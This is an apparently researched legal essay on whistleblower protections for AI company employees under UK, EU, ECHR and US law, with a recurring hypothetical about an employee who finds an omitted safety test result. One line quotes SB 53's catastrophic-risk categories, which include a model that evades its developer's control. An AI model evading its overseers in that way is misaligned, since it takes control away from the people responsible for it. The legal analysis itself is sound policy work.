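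The Foreign Office suspended Stewart within days and revoked her security clearance a week later. In September 2022 it dismissed her, saying it had no role for someone without clearance. She relied on sections 43G and 43H. She had not raised the matter internally, and said she had had no meaningful option to do so. The Foreign Office disputed nearly everything, including whether she had reasonably believed that she would suffer for reporting internally.

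She won in February 2025. *Ex-FCDO official wins 'landmark' whistleblowing case* (Markson, 2025) reports that the tribunal held it was reasonable for her to go to the country's public service broadcaster when the allegations were already public and ministers were disputing them. This was the first ruling that a civil servant could lawfully take unauthorised information straight to the media.

Stewart won only part of her case, as Hall reports in *Afghanistan evacuation whistleblower wins unfair dismissal case against FCDO*. The tribunal upheld her complaint about the loss of her clearance but rejected her complaint about her suspension and her claim of automatic unfair dismissal under section 103A. She won on ordinary unfair dismissal because the Foreign Office had never considered her argument that she was a whistleblower. The ruling came more than three years after the interview, and the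 tribunal left her compensation to a later hearing.

An AI company could easily do as the Foreign Office did, by cutting off an employee's access to its models on security grounds and then dismissing her because she can't work without it. The ruling on clearance suggests that cutting off access could itself count as retaliation. But the section 103A claim failed, which shows that an employee can prove she made a protected disclosure without proving it was the main reason she lost her job.

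The case is a weaker guide for someone who is the first to disclose something. Stewart was backing up allegations that another official had already made, and she went to the BBC. An AI employee who posted a previously undisclosed test result on social media would be in a very different position. Her position would be closer to Stewart's if her company had publicly denied a danger that she knew to be real. Other tribunals are also free to disagree, since a first-instance ruling does not bind them.

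Courts and tribunals may not question parliamentary proceedings, and in 2023 the Employment Tribunal ordered Stewart to delete several passages about committee evidence from her witness statement. The same rule could hinder an AI company employee who told the press that an executive had misled a select committee, because she might not be allowed to use the executive's testimony to explain to a tribunal why she had gone public.

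After the ruling, Elizabeth Gardiner, chief executive of the whistleblowing charity Protect, called for an independent statutory commissioner with powers to investigate whistleblowing in the civil service. In her view, officials whose departments ignore their concerns can currently turn only to the press. Her proposal resembles the independent organisation in the letter's second principle, but it would not help people who work for private AI companies.

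### The Eve case

Eve's information probably qualifies on day 0 if she reasonably believes that the omitted result shows a likely danger to people's safety, even though the omission was lawful. Her internal report is protected immediately and also opens the earlier-report gateway, so she doesn't strictly have to wait 30 days, but the company's silence makes going public look more reasonable. She could also go to an MP at any point. Giving (a), the bare finding, to an established newspaper or broadcaster on day 30 would probably be protected. Giving it (b), the scores, would probably be protected too, especially if the company had denied the finding. Publishing (c), the test method, would probably not be, because a tribunal would struggle to see why someone worried about public safety had to give attackers a method. She could give (c) to an MP or a suitable regulator instead, on much easier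 conditions.

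## Public disclosure under EU law and the European Convention on Human Rights

An employee in the European Union can also be protected for going to the press, but she usually has to report to a public authority first and give it months to act. *Directive (EU) 2019/1937 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), known as the Whistleblower Directive, sets these rules. It required member states to put them into national law by 17 December 2021, so an employee in Dublin, for example, relies on Irish law. National laws may give her more protection than the Directive requires, but not less.

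The United Kingdom had left the EU by that date, but it is still a party to the European Convention on Human Rights, a separate treaty between 46 countries. The Convention's guarantee of free expression can protect disclosures that the Directive does not cover.

### Breaches, suspicions and mistakes

The Directive protects people who disclose "breaches", meaning conduct that is unlawful under EU rules in certain areas, including product safety, consumer protection, public health and data protection, or that defeats the purpose of those rules. For example, a company that split one product into two solely to escape a safety check might commit a breach without breaking any rule.

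The employee doesn't need proof, because the protection covers reasonable suspicions. It also covers information about breaches that are very likely to happen and about attempts to conceal breaches. She must have reasonable grounds to believe that her information is true and falls within the Directive's scope, so she keeps the protection if she makes an honest and reasonable mistake on either point.

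The Directive covers more people than the letter does, including contractors, shareholders, volunteers, unpaid trainees, job applicants, and colleagues and relatives who might face retaliation because of a whistleblower's report. It would normally cover a freelance tester who found a fault in a product, but not a member of the public who found the same fault while using it.

### Reporting before going public

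A company with 50 or more workers must have an internal reporting channel. An employee may use it or go directly to an authority, and the conditions for protection are the same either way. Governments must encourage internal reports where the company can deal with the problem and the employee believes there is no risk of retaliation, but they can't require them.

The company must acknowledge a whistleblower's report within seven days and give her feedback within three months of the acknowledgement. If it never acknowledges the report, the three months start when the seven days run out. National authorities also have seven days to acknowledge a report and three months to give feedback, though they may take up to six months in justified cases.

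Under Article 15, an employee may go public if nobody has taken appropriate action in time, provided she "first reported internally and externally, or directly externally". Both routes include a report to an authority, so an employee who told only her company doesn't meet this condition, even if it has ignored her for a year. In Britain, her unanswered internal report would have met a precondition for going to the press. Under the fourth principle, the failure of an adequate process would have been enough.

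The contrast is even greater when a company has no reporting process. The signatories would let its employees go to the public immediately, whereas under the Directive they would go to an authority. A company could help its staff by setting up the process described in the letter's second principle, with a regulator among the recipients, because a single report would then start both response periods.

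Article 15 is less clear when the two reports are months apart. Suppose an employee tells her company in January and an authority in March. It mentions the internal deadline "or" the authority's, so she could argue that she is free to go public in April, when the company's time expires. That would give the authority only a few weeks, and a careful lawyer would tell her to wait for its deadline too.

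The fourth principle leaves open whether an employee may go public after a polite and reasoned refusal. EU law partly resolves this. According to the Directive's recitals (the explanatory passages before the articles), courts should judge whether the response was appropriate by objective criteria linked to the authority's duty to check the allegations and end any breach. An employee does not meet that test merely by finding the response unconvincing. An authority's decision to close the file because it considers a breach clearly minor can also count as appropriate action.

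### Going directly to the public

Article 15 also lets an employee skip the earlier reports if she has reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may be an "imminent or manifest danger to the public interest", for instance because of an emergency or a risk of irreversible damage. This exception is easier to use than the British one for exceptionally serious matters, because under the Directive a reasonable belief about the danger is enough.

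An employee who learned that a model due for release next week had unlawfully weak safeguards against helping terrorists could probably call a journalist today. An employee worried about what her company might build in five years would have trouble showing that the danger was "imminent", though she could point out that the EU Whistleblower Directive lists irreversible damage as a separate example of a danger that permits public disclosure.

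The other grounds are a risk of retaliation and a low prospect that anyone will deal with the breach effectively, for example because the culprit may destroy evidence or the authority may be involved. Both apply only "in the case of external reporting". Fear that a manager will punish her for an internal complaint is therefore not enough, because she can bypass the manager and report to the authority. She has to show that reporting to the authority would be unsafe or hopeless, which is hard if it accepts anonymous reports.

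The recitals count disclosures to elected officials and civil society organisations as public disclosures, along with those to the press and on social media. An employee who gave documents to an outside AI safety organisation would therefore be making a public disclosure. A German worker who tells a member of the Bundestag also has to satisfy Article 15, whereas a British worker can tell an MP under the easier conditions that apply to regulators.

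These conditions do not apply where a country has its own system for protecting people who speak directly to the press. Sweden's constitution provides one, though it restricts public authorities much more than private employers.

### How much an employee may reveal

Under Article 21, a person who follows the rules incurs no liability for breaking a duty of confidentiality if she had reasonable grounds to believe that the disclosure "was necessary for revealing a breach". This resembles the letter's limit on unnecessary release, but it also settles two points the signatories left open. An employee whose belief was reasonable at the time is protected even if a court later thinks she could have disclosed less. If she includes material she had no reasonable grounds to think necessary, she loses protection only for that material.

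The disclosure must be necessary to reveal the breach, which may take less information than the public would need to understand the danger. An email in which an executive orders staff to ignore a mandatory test would easily meet this condition. A technical file showing how bad the results might have been is less certain to meet it if the email already proves the breach. The same condition applies to trade secrets.

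The protection covers documents that an employee copied or took out of the building in breach of her contract. It doesn't excuse a separate crime, such as hacking into a colleague's account to get them.

Article 3 preserves member states' powers over national security and their rules on classified information, so an employee who published classified results from a government's tests of an AI model could not rely on Article 21. A company can't remove the protection of Article 21 by marking its own papers "confidential", because only public authorities can classify information. Article 3 also preserves lawyers' and doctors' duties of secrecy.

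The Directive is much more specific than the letter about retaliation. Article 19 prohibits every form of it, including threats, and lists fifteen groups of examples, such as bad references, blacklisting and damage to someone's reputation on social media. Exclusion from a share sale is not listed, but "financial loss" is, and should cover it. Article 24 prevents employers from using contracts to remove any of these rights.

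The rule on proof may help employees more than the list does. Once a person shows that she made a protected disclosure and then suffered a detriment, the court must presume that the disclosure was the reason, and the employer must prove that it had justified grounds. If this rule had applied in Josie Stewart's case, the Foreign Office would have had to justify her dismissal.

### The AI Act and the AI Office

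Under Article 87 of the EU's 2024 AI Act, the Directive "shall apply to the reporting of infringements of this Regulation" and to the protection of people who report them (reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87*). Before this took effect on 2 August 2026, an employee at an AI company could rely on the Directive only if the problem also broke another EU rule, such as data protection law.

The EU amended the AI Act a few days before that date. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which took effect on 27 July, left Article 87 and its starting date unchanged but postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems, to December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The delay affects whistleblowers indirectly. An employee who sees her company selling a biased hiring tool can't yet report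 a breach of the high-risk rules, because the company doesn't yet have to follow them, so she needs to find another law that it has broken.

The EU did not add the AI Act to the annex that defines the Directive's scope when it adopted the law, although it had done so for its rules on digital markets and crypto-assets. A national whistleblower statute that simply copied the annex may therefore not mention AI. An employee in that country could argue that the AI Act, as a regulation, applies without national legislation, but she might have to win that argument before a court considered her disclosure.

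A report about a leading AI model would most likely go to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The Office opened an online reporting channel on 24 November 2025 (MLex, *New tool for whistleblowing on EU's AI law has launched, Commission says*, 2025). According to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, the channel is for people professionally connected to a company that provides these models or other AI systems the Office supervises. They can write in any official EU language, attach documents and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox without giving their names.

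The Office has set itself deadlines similar to those for national authorities. eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* lists them as seven working days to confirm receipt, fourteen to decide whether the case falls within the Office's powers, and three months to give feedback, or six in exceptional circumstances. Article 6 of the Directive treats a report to an EU body like a report to a national authority, so a message to the AI Office can be a step towards a later public disclosure. The Office promised confidentiality to people who used the channel in its first eight months, but they had no automatic protection if their employers identified them.

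The AI Office could do little with a report at first, because its power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models also began on 2 August 2026. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates its first formal requests to companies to 24 August. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that the evaluation unit had 36 staff. An employee might see this as a low prospect of effective action and want to go straight to the press. Her argument would probably fail, because that ground depends on the "particular circumstances of the case", and the staff shortage affects every case.

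Location is a larger obstacle. According to the whistleblowing guide at artificialintelligenceact.eu, the protection applies when EU law governs the working relationship. An engineer in San Francisco can send the AI Office a report about a model sold in Europe, but if her American employer dismisses her for it, she will usually have to rely on American law.

### Dangers that break no rule

The Directive's stated purpose is to improve the enforcement of EU law, so it is less useful than the British rules to many employees who want to report a danger that breaks no law.

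The AI Act narrows this gap for the largest models. Under Article 55, companies must test general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk", assess and reduce that risk, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The website artificialintelligenceact.eu gives the example of an employee who reports that such a model has inadequate cybersecurity. Staff at Bullock and Arnold's invented company, which has weak safeguards against cyberattacks, would also have good reason to suspect a breach of Article 55.

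The AI Act does not cover some other dangers. A smaller model may fall below the threshold for systemic risk, and a company may break a voluntary safety promise without breaking the Act, as in Jacob Hilton's example of rushed safety tests. Article 2(8), as reproduced in ETO AGORA, an online collection of AI laws, also excludes "any research, testing or development activity" before a model goes on the market. A company could use this to argue that the Act does not yet apply to an alarming laboratory result. The argument is weaker for the largest models, since a duty to assess and reduce risks makes little sense if it begins only after release.

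National law sometimes protects disclosures that EU law does not. Ireland's Protected Disclosures Act 2014 covers dangers to health or safety in almost the same words as the British legislation, and France's whistleblower law covers threats to the general interest. Several American AI companies have their European headquarters in Dublin, so the Irish law may matter more in practice than one would expect for a small country.

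### Guja, Heinisch and Halet

Article 10 of the Convention protects freedom of expression, and the European Court of Human Rights applies it to whistleblowers case by case. After going through her national courts, an employee can complain to the Court that the state failed to protect her, but she can't sue her company there.

The leading case is *Guja v. Moldova* (2008). Iacob Guja ran the press office of Moldova's Prosecutor General. He gave a newspaper two letters, one of which showed the deputy speaker of parliament pressing the Prosecutor General to intervene in a case against four police officers. His employer dismissed him. The Court held that a person should normally go to a superior or another competent authority and may turn to the public only "as a last resort", where the alternatives are clearly impracticable. It then weighed six matters:

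1. whether the person had another effective way to raise the issue
2. how strongly the public interest favoured disclosure
3. whether the information was authentic
4. how much harm the disclosure did to the employer
5. whether the person acted in good faith
6. how severe the punishment was

The Court found for Guja on every criterion. Moldovan law gave him no procedure to follow, and the Prosecutor General had known of the pressure for about six months without resisting it. The letters were genuine, and Guja had nothing to gain. The public's interest in learning of political interference outweighed the damage to confidence in the prosecutors, and his dismissal was the heaviest penalty available. Moldova reinstated him after the judgment but dismissed him again within weeks. He took a second case to Strasbourg and won in 2018.

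*Heinisch v. Germany* (2011) applied the same approach to a company. Brigitte Heinisch was a geriatric nurse in a Berlin care home run by a company that the city mostly owned. For more than a year she told managers that there were too few staff to look after the patients properly. She then filed a criminal complaint for fraud, which prosecutors soon dropped, and the company dismissed her without notice after a leaflet mentioned the complaint. The Court found in her favour because she had raised her concerns internally first and her allegations had a factual basis, even if she had overstated the legal charge. It accepted that the company had a commercial interest in its reputation, but considered the care of vulnerable people more important. It was also concerned that her dismissal would discourage other care workers from speaking out.

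Heinisch's main disclosure was to prosecutors, so her case is of limited help to someone who goes to the press. It is more useful on the question of evidence. A warning about a dangerous model can be reasonable even if the authority that receives it decides not to act.

The most important case for disclosures about lawful risks is *Halet v. Luxembourg* (2023). In 2012, Raphaël Halet, an employee of the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC), gave a journalist sixteen documents, mostly tax returns. A colleague's leak had already exposed how multinational companies legally reduced their taxes through Luxembourg. PwC dismissed Halet, and a Luxembourg court fined him €1,000, reasoning that his documents added too little to the debate to justify the harm to PwC. A seven-judge chamber of the European Court of Human Rights agreed with Luxembourg in 2021. The Court's Grand Chamber reversed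 that decision by twelve votes to five and awarded him €15,000 in damages.

The Grand Chamber held that the public interest can extend beyond illegal acts to lawful but reprehensible conduct and to matters that provoke serious public controversy, though the case for disclosure is usually strongest where someone has broken the law. The judges also agreed with the Luxembourg courts that only the media offered Halet an effective route, because the practices were lawful and part of the firm's normal business. This reasoning would suit many AI employees, because a company that knowingly accepts a lawful risk is unlikely to learn much from a report of it, and a regulator can do little about conduct that breaks no rule.

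Nobody disputed that the documents were authentic or that Halet had acted without malice or hope of profit. The Court accepted that PwC had suffered some harm and that its clients had a right to confidentiality, but it gave more weight to the public interest because a debate can continue for years and later disclosures can add to it. It considered a criminal fine on top of a dismissal disproportionate, even though the fine was small.

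The Convention therefore comes closer than the Directive to what the signatories asked for, because it can protect a public warning about a lawful danger after other routes have failed or where none would work. In *Bucur and Toma v. Romania* (2013), the Court even ruled for an intelligence officer who had revealed illegal telephone tapping at a press conference. But because the Court applies a balancing test, employees have little certainty in advance that they will be protected. In Halet's case, judges in Luxembourg and Strasbourg disagreed for years about the same sixteen documents, and the final ruling came more than a decade after he handed them over.

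### The Eve case

The Directive helps Eve only if she reasonably believes that the omitted result points to a breach, such as a failure to reduce a systemic risk. If so, it protects her even if the omission turns out to be lawful. Her company's silence does not let her go public on day 30, or even on about day 98, when its time to respond runs out. If she reports to the AI Office on day 30, she can go public from about day 130 if it has taken no appropriate action, or from about day 220 if the case is exceptional. If she had reported to both the company and the Office on day 0, those dates would be about day 100 and day 190. She can go to the press on day 30 only if she reasonably believes that the danger is imminent or manifest, or that a report to the authorities would be unsafe or futile. She may then reveal (a), the finding, and (b), the scores, if she reasonably thinks the scores are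 necessary to show the breach. She may not reveal (c), the test method, because the public doesn't need it. If she knows that the omission was lawful, she would have to rely on *Halet* or on a broader national law. *Halet* sets no fixed waiting period and would probably favour revealing (a), but if she revealed (c), a court would weigh heavily against her the help it gives attackers.

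## Why US law mostly stops at the regulator

An employee in London or Dublin who takes a warning to a newspaper has legal protection if she meets certain conditions. An employee in San Francisco, where several of the leading AI companies have their headquarters, usually has no such protection. California protects employees who report to their company or to the government, but neither of its main whistleblower provisions for AI staff covers disclosures to the press.

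The United States has no general whistleblower law for private companies. The Institute for Law & AI explains that Congress has instead protected employees one industry at a time, with separate statutes for railway workers and food packers. Congress has not yet passed such a statute for AI, so an AI company's employee depends mostly on state law for protection.

### California's general law and SB 53

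Section 1102.5 of the California Labor Code covers employees in every industry, but not contractors. An employee may report to a government or law enforcement agency, a public body holding an inquiry, her superiors, or a colleague with authority to investigate. She needs reasonable cause to believe that her information reveals a violation of federal, state or local law, so the section does not help an employee whose evidence concerns a danger that breaks no law.

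California narrowed that gap with the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025. It applies to "frontier developers", which are companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and avoid materially false or misleading statements about those risks. In January 2026, OpenAI was the only company publicly known to meet both thresholds, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*.

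A company that breaks one of these duties now violates state law, so any of its employees can report it under section 1102.5. If OpenAI puts its testing commitments in the plan it must publish, an employee who sees the company break them, as in Jacob Hilton's example, can tell the state's Attorney General.

Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, warned of a weakness in this approach while California was still considering what to do. If whistleblowers were protected only when a company broke its own policies, companies would have a reason to adopt weak ones. SB 53 reduces the problem by making the plan compulsory, but a company can still promise less in it, which leaves its staff less to report.

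SB 53 also protects reports of some dangers that break no law, but only if the employee making the report is "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". The scope of that definition is unclear. An engineer who guards a model against theft arguably qualifies, since a theft that leads to injury or loss of property is a critical safety incident. But a court could limit the definition to the safety team, or even to part of it.

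She must reasonably believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety resulting from a "catastrophic risk". SB 53 defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also happen in one of these ways:

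- The model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- It carries out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

A risk of 49 deaths does not qualify, and neither does the risk that a model would help terrorists plan bombings with conventional explosives, however many people they might kill. The Institute for Law & AI used the explosives example to criticize an earlier draft, and it applies equally to the final text. An employee may also have good evidence that a safeguard is broken but be unable to say how many people would be hurt.

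Early drafts of the bill also covered contractors and board members, but amendments in early September 2025 removed them, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. Sunny Gandhi, whose organisation Encode AI co-sponsored the bill, told the newspaper that legislators had to balance public safety against the companies' fear of losing trade secrets and being "dragged in public". The article also suggests that most employees are protected only once someone has been hurt, which seems to be a misreading. Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident do involve actual harm, but the law uses that term to help define who is covered. Covered employees may report a risk, which can exist before anyone is hurt.

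Under SB 53, a covered employee can report a catastrophic risk to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a superior, or another covered employee with the power to investigate or correct it. Members of Congress might not count as a federal authority. Journalists do not, and the law makes no exception for emergencies.

Outside testers have even less protection. Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* notes that a non-disclosure agreement can stop them from telling a regulator, let alone the public, about a catastrophic risk. For employees, Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) explains that companies may not adopt or enforce contracts that prevent disclosures SB 53 protects. But the law doesn't protect disclosures to the press, so an ordinary confidentiality agreement can still forbid those.

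Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports. The company must update the employee every month on what it is doing about her report, and must update its officers and directors every quarter. This meets part of the letter's second principle. The channel would not be an "adequate process" in the signatories' sense, because the reports don't go to a regulator or an independent organisation. SB 53 also does not explicitly stop a company from trying to find out who made a report.

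If the company retaliates, the employee can sue for damages and ask a court to intervene while the case continues. Once she shows that her report contributed to how she was treated, the company has to prove that it would have treated her the same way without it. The state can also fine the company up to $10,000 per violation, which is a small amount for a company with revenue above $500 million.

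### New York and the judges

New York passed an AI safety law, the RAISE Act, in 2025, but left whistleblower protection to section 740 of the state's existing Labor Law. That section protects a worker who reasonably believes that her employer's conduct poses "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety", even if the conduct is lawful. It sets no minimum number of deaths and doesn't list particular weapons or crimes, and a serious danger to one person can be enough. It also covers many contractors.

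New York's section 740 is stricter than California's law about the order of reports. A worker normally has to make a good-faith effort to tell her employer before she goes to a public body, though she can skip this step in some cases, including when there is an imminent and serious danger. Even then, section 740 protects disclosures only to a supervisor or a public body.

An employee fired for talking to a newspaper could still sue for wrongful termination in violation of public policy, a claim that judges created. Gantt, a Harvard law student, thinks such a claim might succeed where the employee disclosed a serious risk. A court might well sympathise with an engineer who had shown a reporter evidence of an imminent attack. But the outcome depends heavily on the facts and on the state, and even a lawyer would struggle to predict it before she contacted the reporter.

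### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Senators Chuck Grassley, a Republican, and Chris Coons, a Democrat, introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (S.1792) in 2025. It would create a national rule covering current and former employees and independent contractors, and would apply to far more companies than SB 53 does.

Under the bill, a person could report a violation of federal law or "any failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security. She could also report a security lapse that might let someone steal an advanced AI system, such as the weak access controls that William Saunders described at OpenAI. In each case, a reasonable belief would be enough.

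The words "substantial and specific" come from the law that protects federal employees. A federal appeals court interpreted them in 2010 in the case of Teresa Chambers, whom the government had dismissed as chief of the US Park Police after she told The Washington Post that she had too few officers to keep parks and roads safe. The court held that the test depends on how likely the harm is, how soon it might happen and how serious it would be. Chambers won her job back the next year. The test suits an employee who can describe a particular failure in a particular model. Someone who thinks that AI in general will end badly would probably not meet it, and it would also be hard to meet for harm that is unlikely or many years away.

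The words about failing to respond appropriately are new. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, an analysis of the bill for AIWI (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, July 2026), recommends deleting them. It argues that an employee would have to prove both that a danger existed and that the company had handled it badly, and that the company could cite almost any response, however superficial, as a defence. The words do add a burden, though it would matter less to an employee whose company had never replied.

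The bill offers good remedies to people who win: their job back, double back pay with interest, and damages. No contract could remove these rights. But the bill does not mention equity, which makes up 44 to 57% of an Anthropic engineer's pay, according to self-reported figures. It also does not prohibit companies from writing agreements that appear to forbid reports. Sayidali and colleagues cite a March 2026 report from Congress's audit office, which found that sweeping non-disclosure agreements deter people even when they are unenforceable, because employees don't know they are unenforceable.

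Permitted recipients include regulators, law enforcement agencies, people in the company who can deal with the problem, and any member or committee of Congress. Going to Congress would give employees an indirect route to the public, much as going to an MP does for British workers. The Constitution protects members from lawsuits over what they say in congressional proceedings. In 1971 Senator Mike Gravel used that protection to read parts of the Pentagon Papers, a secret government history of the Vietnam War, into a subcommittee's record.

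The bill does not mention disclosure directly to the public. Its sponsors were mainly concerned with disclosures to the federal government, including Congress. *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), an announcement from Senator Chris Coons's office, objects that companies' agreements discourage such disclosures.

### What happened to the bills of 2026

In June 2026 Grassley and Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Because Congress treats that bill as one it must pass, Sayidali and colleagues thought this gave the protections their best chance of a vote. The amendment was still a proposal when they wrote on 20 August.

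The same month, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) says the draft would have turned leading state laws on transparency, audits and retaliation against whistleblowers into national standards. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* notes that some groups opposed the draft from the start.

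On 23 July the two representatives introduced the FRONTIER Act, a bill drawn from part of that draft (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). The bill seems to leave out the draft's whistleblower protections. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026) lists audits, incident reports and a power for the Secretary of Commerce to suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, but no section on whistleblowers. The House sent the bill to two committees the day it was introduced. Committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

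The FRONTIER Act could affect whistleblowers even without mentioning them. It would stop states from imposing their own duties on AI developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reports, and the summary names SB 53 as a target. California employees could still report violations of the new federal duties, because section 1102.5 covers federal law and the bill preserves laws of general application. It is less clear whether SB 53's separate protection for reports of lawful dangers would survive. If it didn't, an employee who warned the Secretary of Commerce about a danger that broke no law might have less protection than she has now, even though the Secretary would have a new power to stop a dangerous model.

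### Should the public be on the list?

California law protects employees when they report to the government or within the company, but "not when they disclose information to private third parties or the press", according to Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) quotes him on the three researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in autumn 2026 over an alleged leak to an outside AI safety organisation. Bullock knew of no law that protected disclosure to such an organisation and added that "it probably shouldn't be" protected. He did not say whether he thought the same about disclosure to the press, and he did not think the lack of legal protection meant that OpenAI had been right to dismiss the researchers.

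The Institute for Law & AI gives two reasons for keeping disclosures within government. If the law protected every disclosure about advanced models, a company could obtain a rival's secrets by hiring its staff, and publishing the details of a dangerous capability could help someone reproduce it. Employees could report concerns to a secure government office with less risk of either.

That argument depends on the office being able to act. California's Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene over a danger that breaks no law. The Office of Emergency Services has no clear power to make a company change course, and no federal authority has established jurisdiction over such risks. The law may therefore protect an employee for telling an official who can't help her. Officials can still investigate possible violations. In autumn 2026 the Attorney General subpoenaed OpenAI over cybersecurity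 incidents, and the Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into safety practices at OpenAI and Anthropic. Insiders could help both inquiries considerably. But some of OpenAI's incidents were already public by then, one of them only because independent researchers had revealed it.

AIWI published two different answers in July 2026, and Karl Koch and Abra Ganz helped write both. Their best-practice guide, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *AI Whistleblowing Law*, accepts that international best practice protects public disclosure of grave dangers and of wrongdoing that nobody has addressed. It nevertheless declines to recommend this for American laws because it is "unprecedented in the US". The analysis of S.1792 that they wrote with Gitau and Sayidali also calls it unprecedented, but recommends it anyway. An employee could go public if she met any one of three conditions:

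- She had reported through an internal or external channel, and nobody had taken adequate action within a reasonable period.
- She reasonably believed that there was an imminent and serious danger to public safety or health.
- She reasonably believed that a report would be futile or would lead to retaliation or the concealment of evidence.

Classified information would remain outside the protection.

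The proposal is close to the fourth principle and in some ways more generous. It includes an exception for urgent danger, which the signatories left out, and an employee who feared retaliation would not have to report first. Unlike in the EU, an unanswered report to the company alone would be enough to allow public disclosure. The proposal doesn't define "adequate action", so it is unclear whether a polite and reasoned refusal would count. It also doesn't limit how much the employee may reveal. Companies would surely object to that, and a requirement to publish only what the warning needs would partly address their objection with little burden on most whistleblowers.

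### Is it really unprecedented?

For decades, federal employees have had protection for going to the press. Robert MacLean was an air marshal in Las Vegas. In July 2003 the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) briefed its marshals about a plot to hijack airliners, and a few days later it cancelled their overnight missions from Las Vegas. A supervisor told MacLean the agency wanted to save money on hotels. He called the inspector general's office, where an agent said nothing could be done. He then told a reporter at MSNBC. Members of Congress protested when the story appeared, and the TSA restored the missions within 24 hours. It dismissed MacLean in 2006, after learning that he was the source.

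The federal Whistleblower Protection Act protects "any disclosure" that an employee reasonably believes shows a violation of law or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. It doesn't limit who may receive the information, unless the information is classified or a law specifically prohibits its disclosure. In *Department of Homeland Security v. MacLean* (2015), the government argued that the TSA's secrecy regulations were such a law, but the Supreme Court held by seven votes to two that an agency's regulations did not count. MacLean had tried two other routes before he went to the press, but the Act did not require him to.

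The outcome was different for two private-sector employees, Nicholas Tides and Matthew Neumann, who audited computer controls at Boeing. In 2007 they gave a Seattle Post-Intelligencer reporter information about problems with the company's audits, and Boeing dismissed them. They relied on the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a 2002 law that protects employees of listed companies who report fraud to a federal agency, to Congress or to a supervisor. They argued that a newspaper story could also bring information to Congress or an agency. In *Tides v. Boeing* (2011), the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit, which includes California, rejected the argument because Congress had listed who could receive a protected report, whereas its rule for federal employees used the broader words "any disclosure".

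S.1792 protects disclosures to nearly the same list of recipients as Sarbanes-Oxley, and Grassley helped write both the bill and the whistleblower section of the earlier law. A court would therefore probably treat the bill's omission of the press as deliberate, so an AI employee could not rely on a judge to extend protection to press disclosures.

*Tides* concerned one statute, however, and at least one state protects some private employees who go public. Since 2020, section 741 of New York's Labor Law has protected health care workers who tell a news outlet, or post on social media, about poor patient care or unsafe working conditions. A worker normally has to tell a supervisor first and give the employer a reasonable opportunity to correct the problem. She can skip this step if the threat is imminent and she reasonably believes that telling a supervisor would not get the problem corrected.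 Nurses at private hospitals in New York thus already have a protection very like the fourth principle.

Legislators have rarely protected private employees who go to the press, and have not done so for employees of AI companies, but "unprecedented in the US" is wrong as a general claim. Ganz and Koch gave no other reason for leaving public disclosure out of their guide, so their refusal looks like a judgement about what American legislators would accept. MacLean's case is also some evidence that going public can work. His internal complaint and call to the inspector general achieved nothing, but the TSA changed its decision within a day of his going public.

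An AI company could object that these precedents are poor guides to its industry. A federal agency has no competitors to copy its work, and a nurse who describes a dirty ward reveals nothing of commercial value, but an AI researcher may hold information worth billions of dollars. That is a good reason to be careful about which documents she may publish, but a much weaker reason to stop her from saying that a test went wrong.

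### The Eve case

Suppose Eve works in California for a company subject to all of SB 53's duties. If she reasonably believes that leaving out the test result made the safety report materially misleading about a catastrophic risk, she can tell the Attorney General on day 0 and stay protected even if the omission turns out to be lawful. If she knows the omission was lawful, she is protected only if she is a covered employee and the danger reaches SB 53's threshold. She could give the Attorney General (a), the finding, and (b), the scores. She could include (c), the test method, more safely if she suspects a violation, because the federal immunity for revealing trade secrets to officials is limited to such cases. If she goes to a newspaper on day 30, neither California statute protects her, even for (a) and even if her company has stayed silent. If S.1792 became law, she could use that silence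 as evidence that the company had failed to respond, and she could tell a member of Congress but not a reporter. Under AIWI's proposed conditions, she could publish (a) and (b) on day 30 if a court thought a month was a reasonable time to wait. The proposal does not clearly rule out publishing (c).

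## What the law lets an employee reveal of a trade secret

The letter's third principle lets employees raise concerns in public so long as they protect the company's trade secrets, but the fourth has no such condition. A company that accepted the fourth principle would promise not to retaliate against an employee who published a trade secret after other processes had failed, provided she released no more than necessary. Companies have an obvious reason to refuse, since they can't take back a training method once a competitor has read about it.

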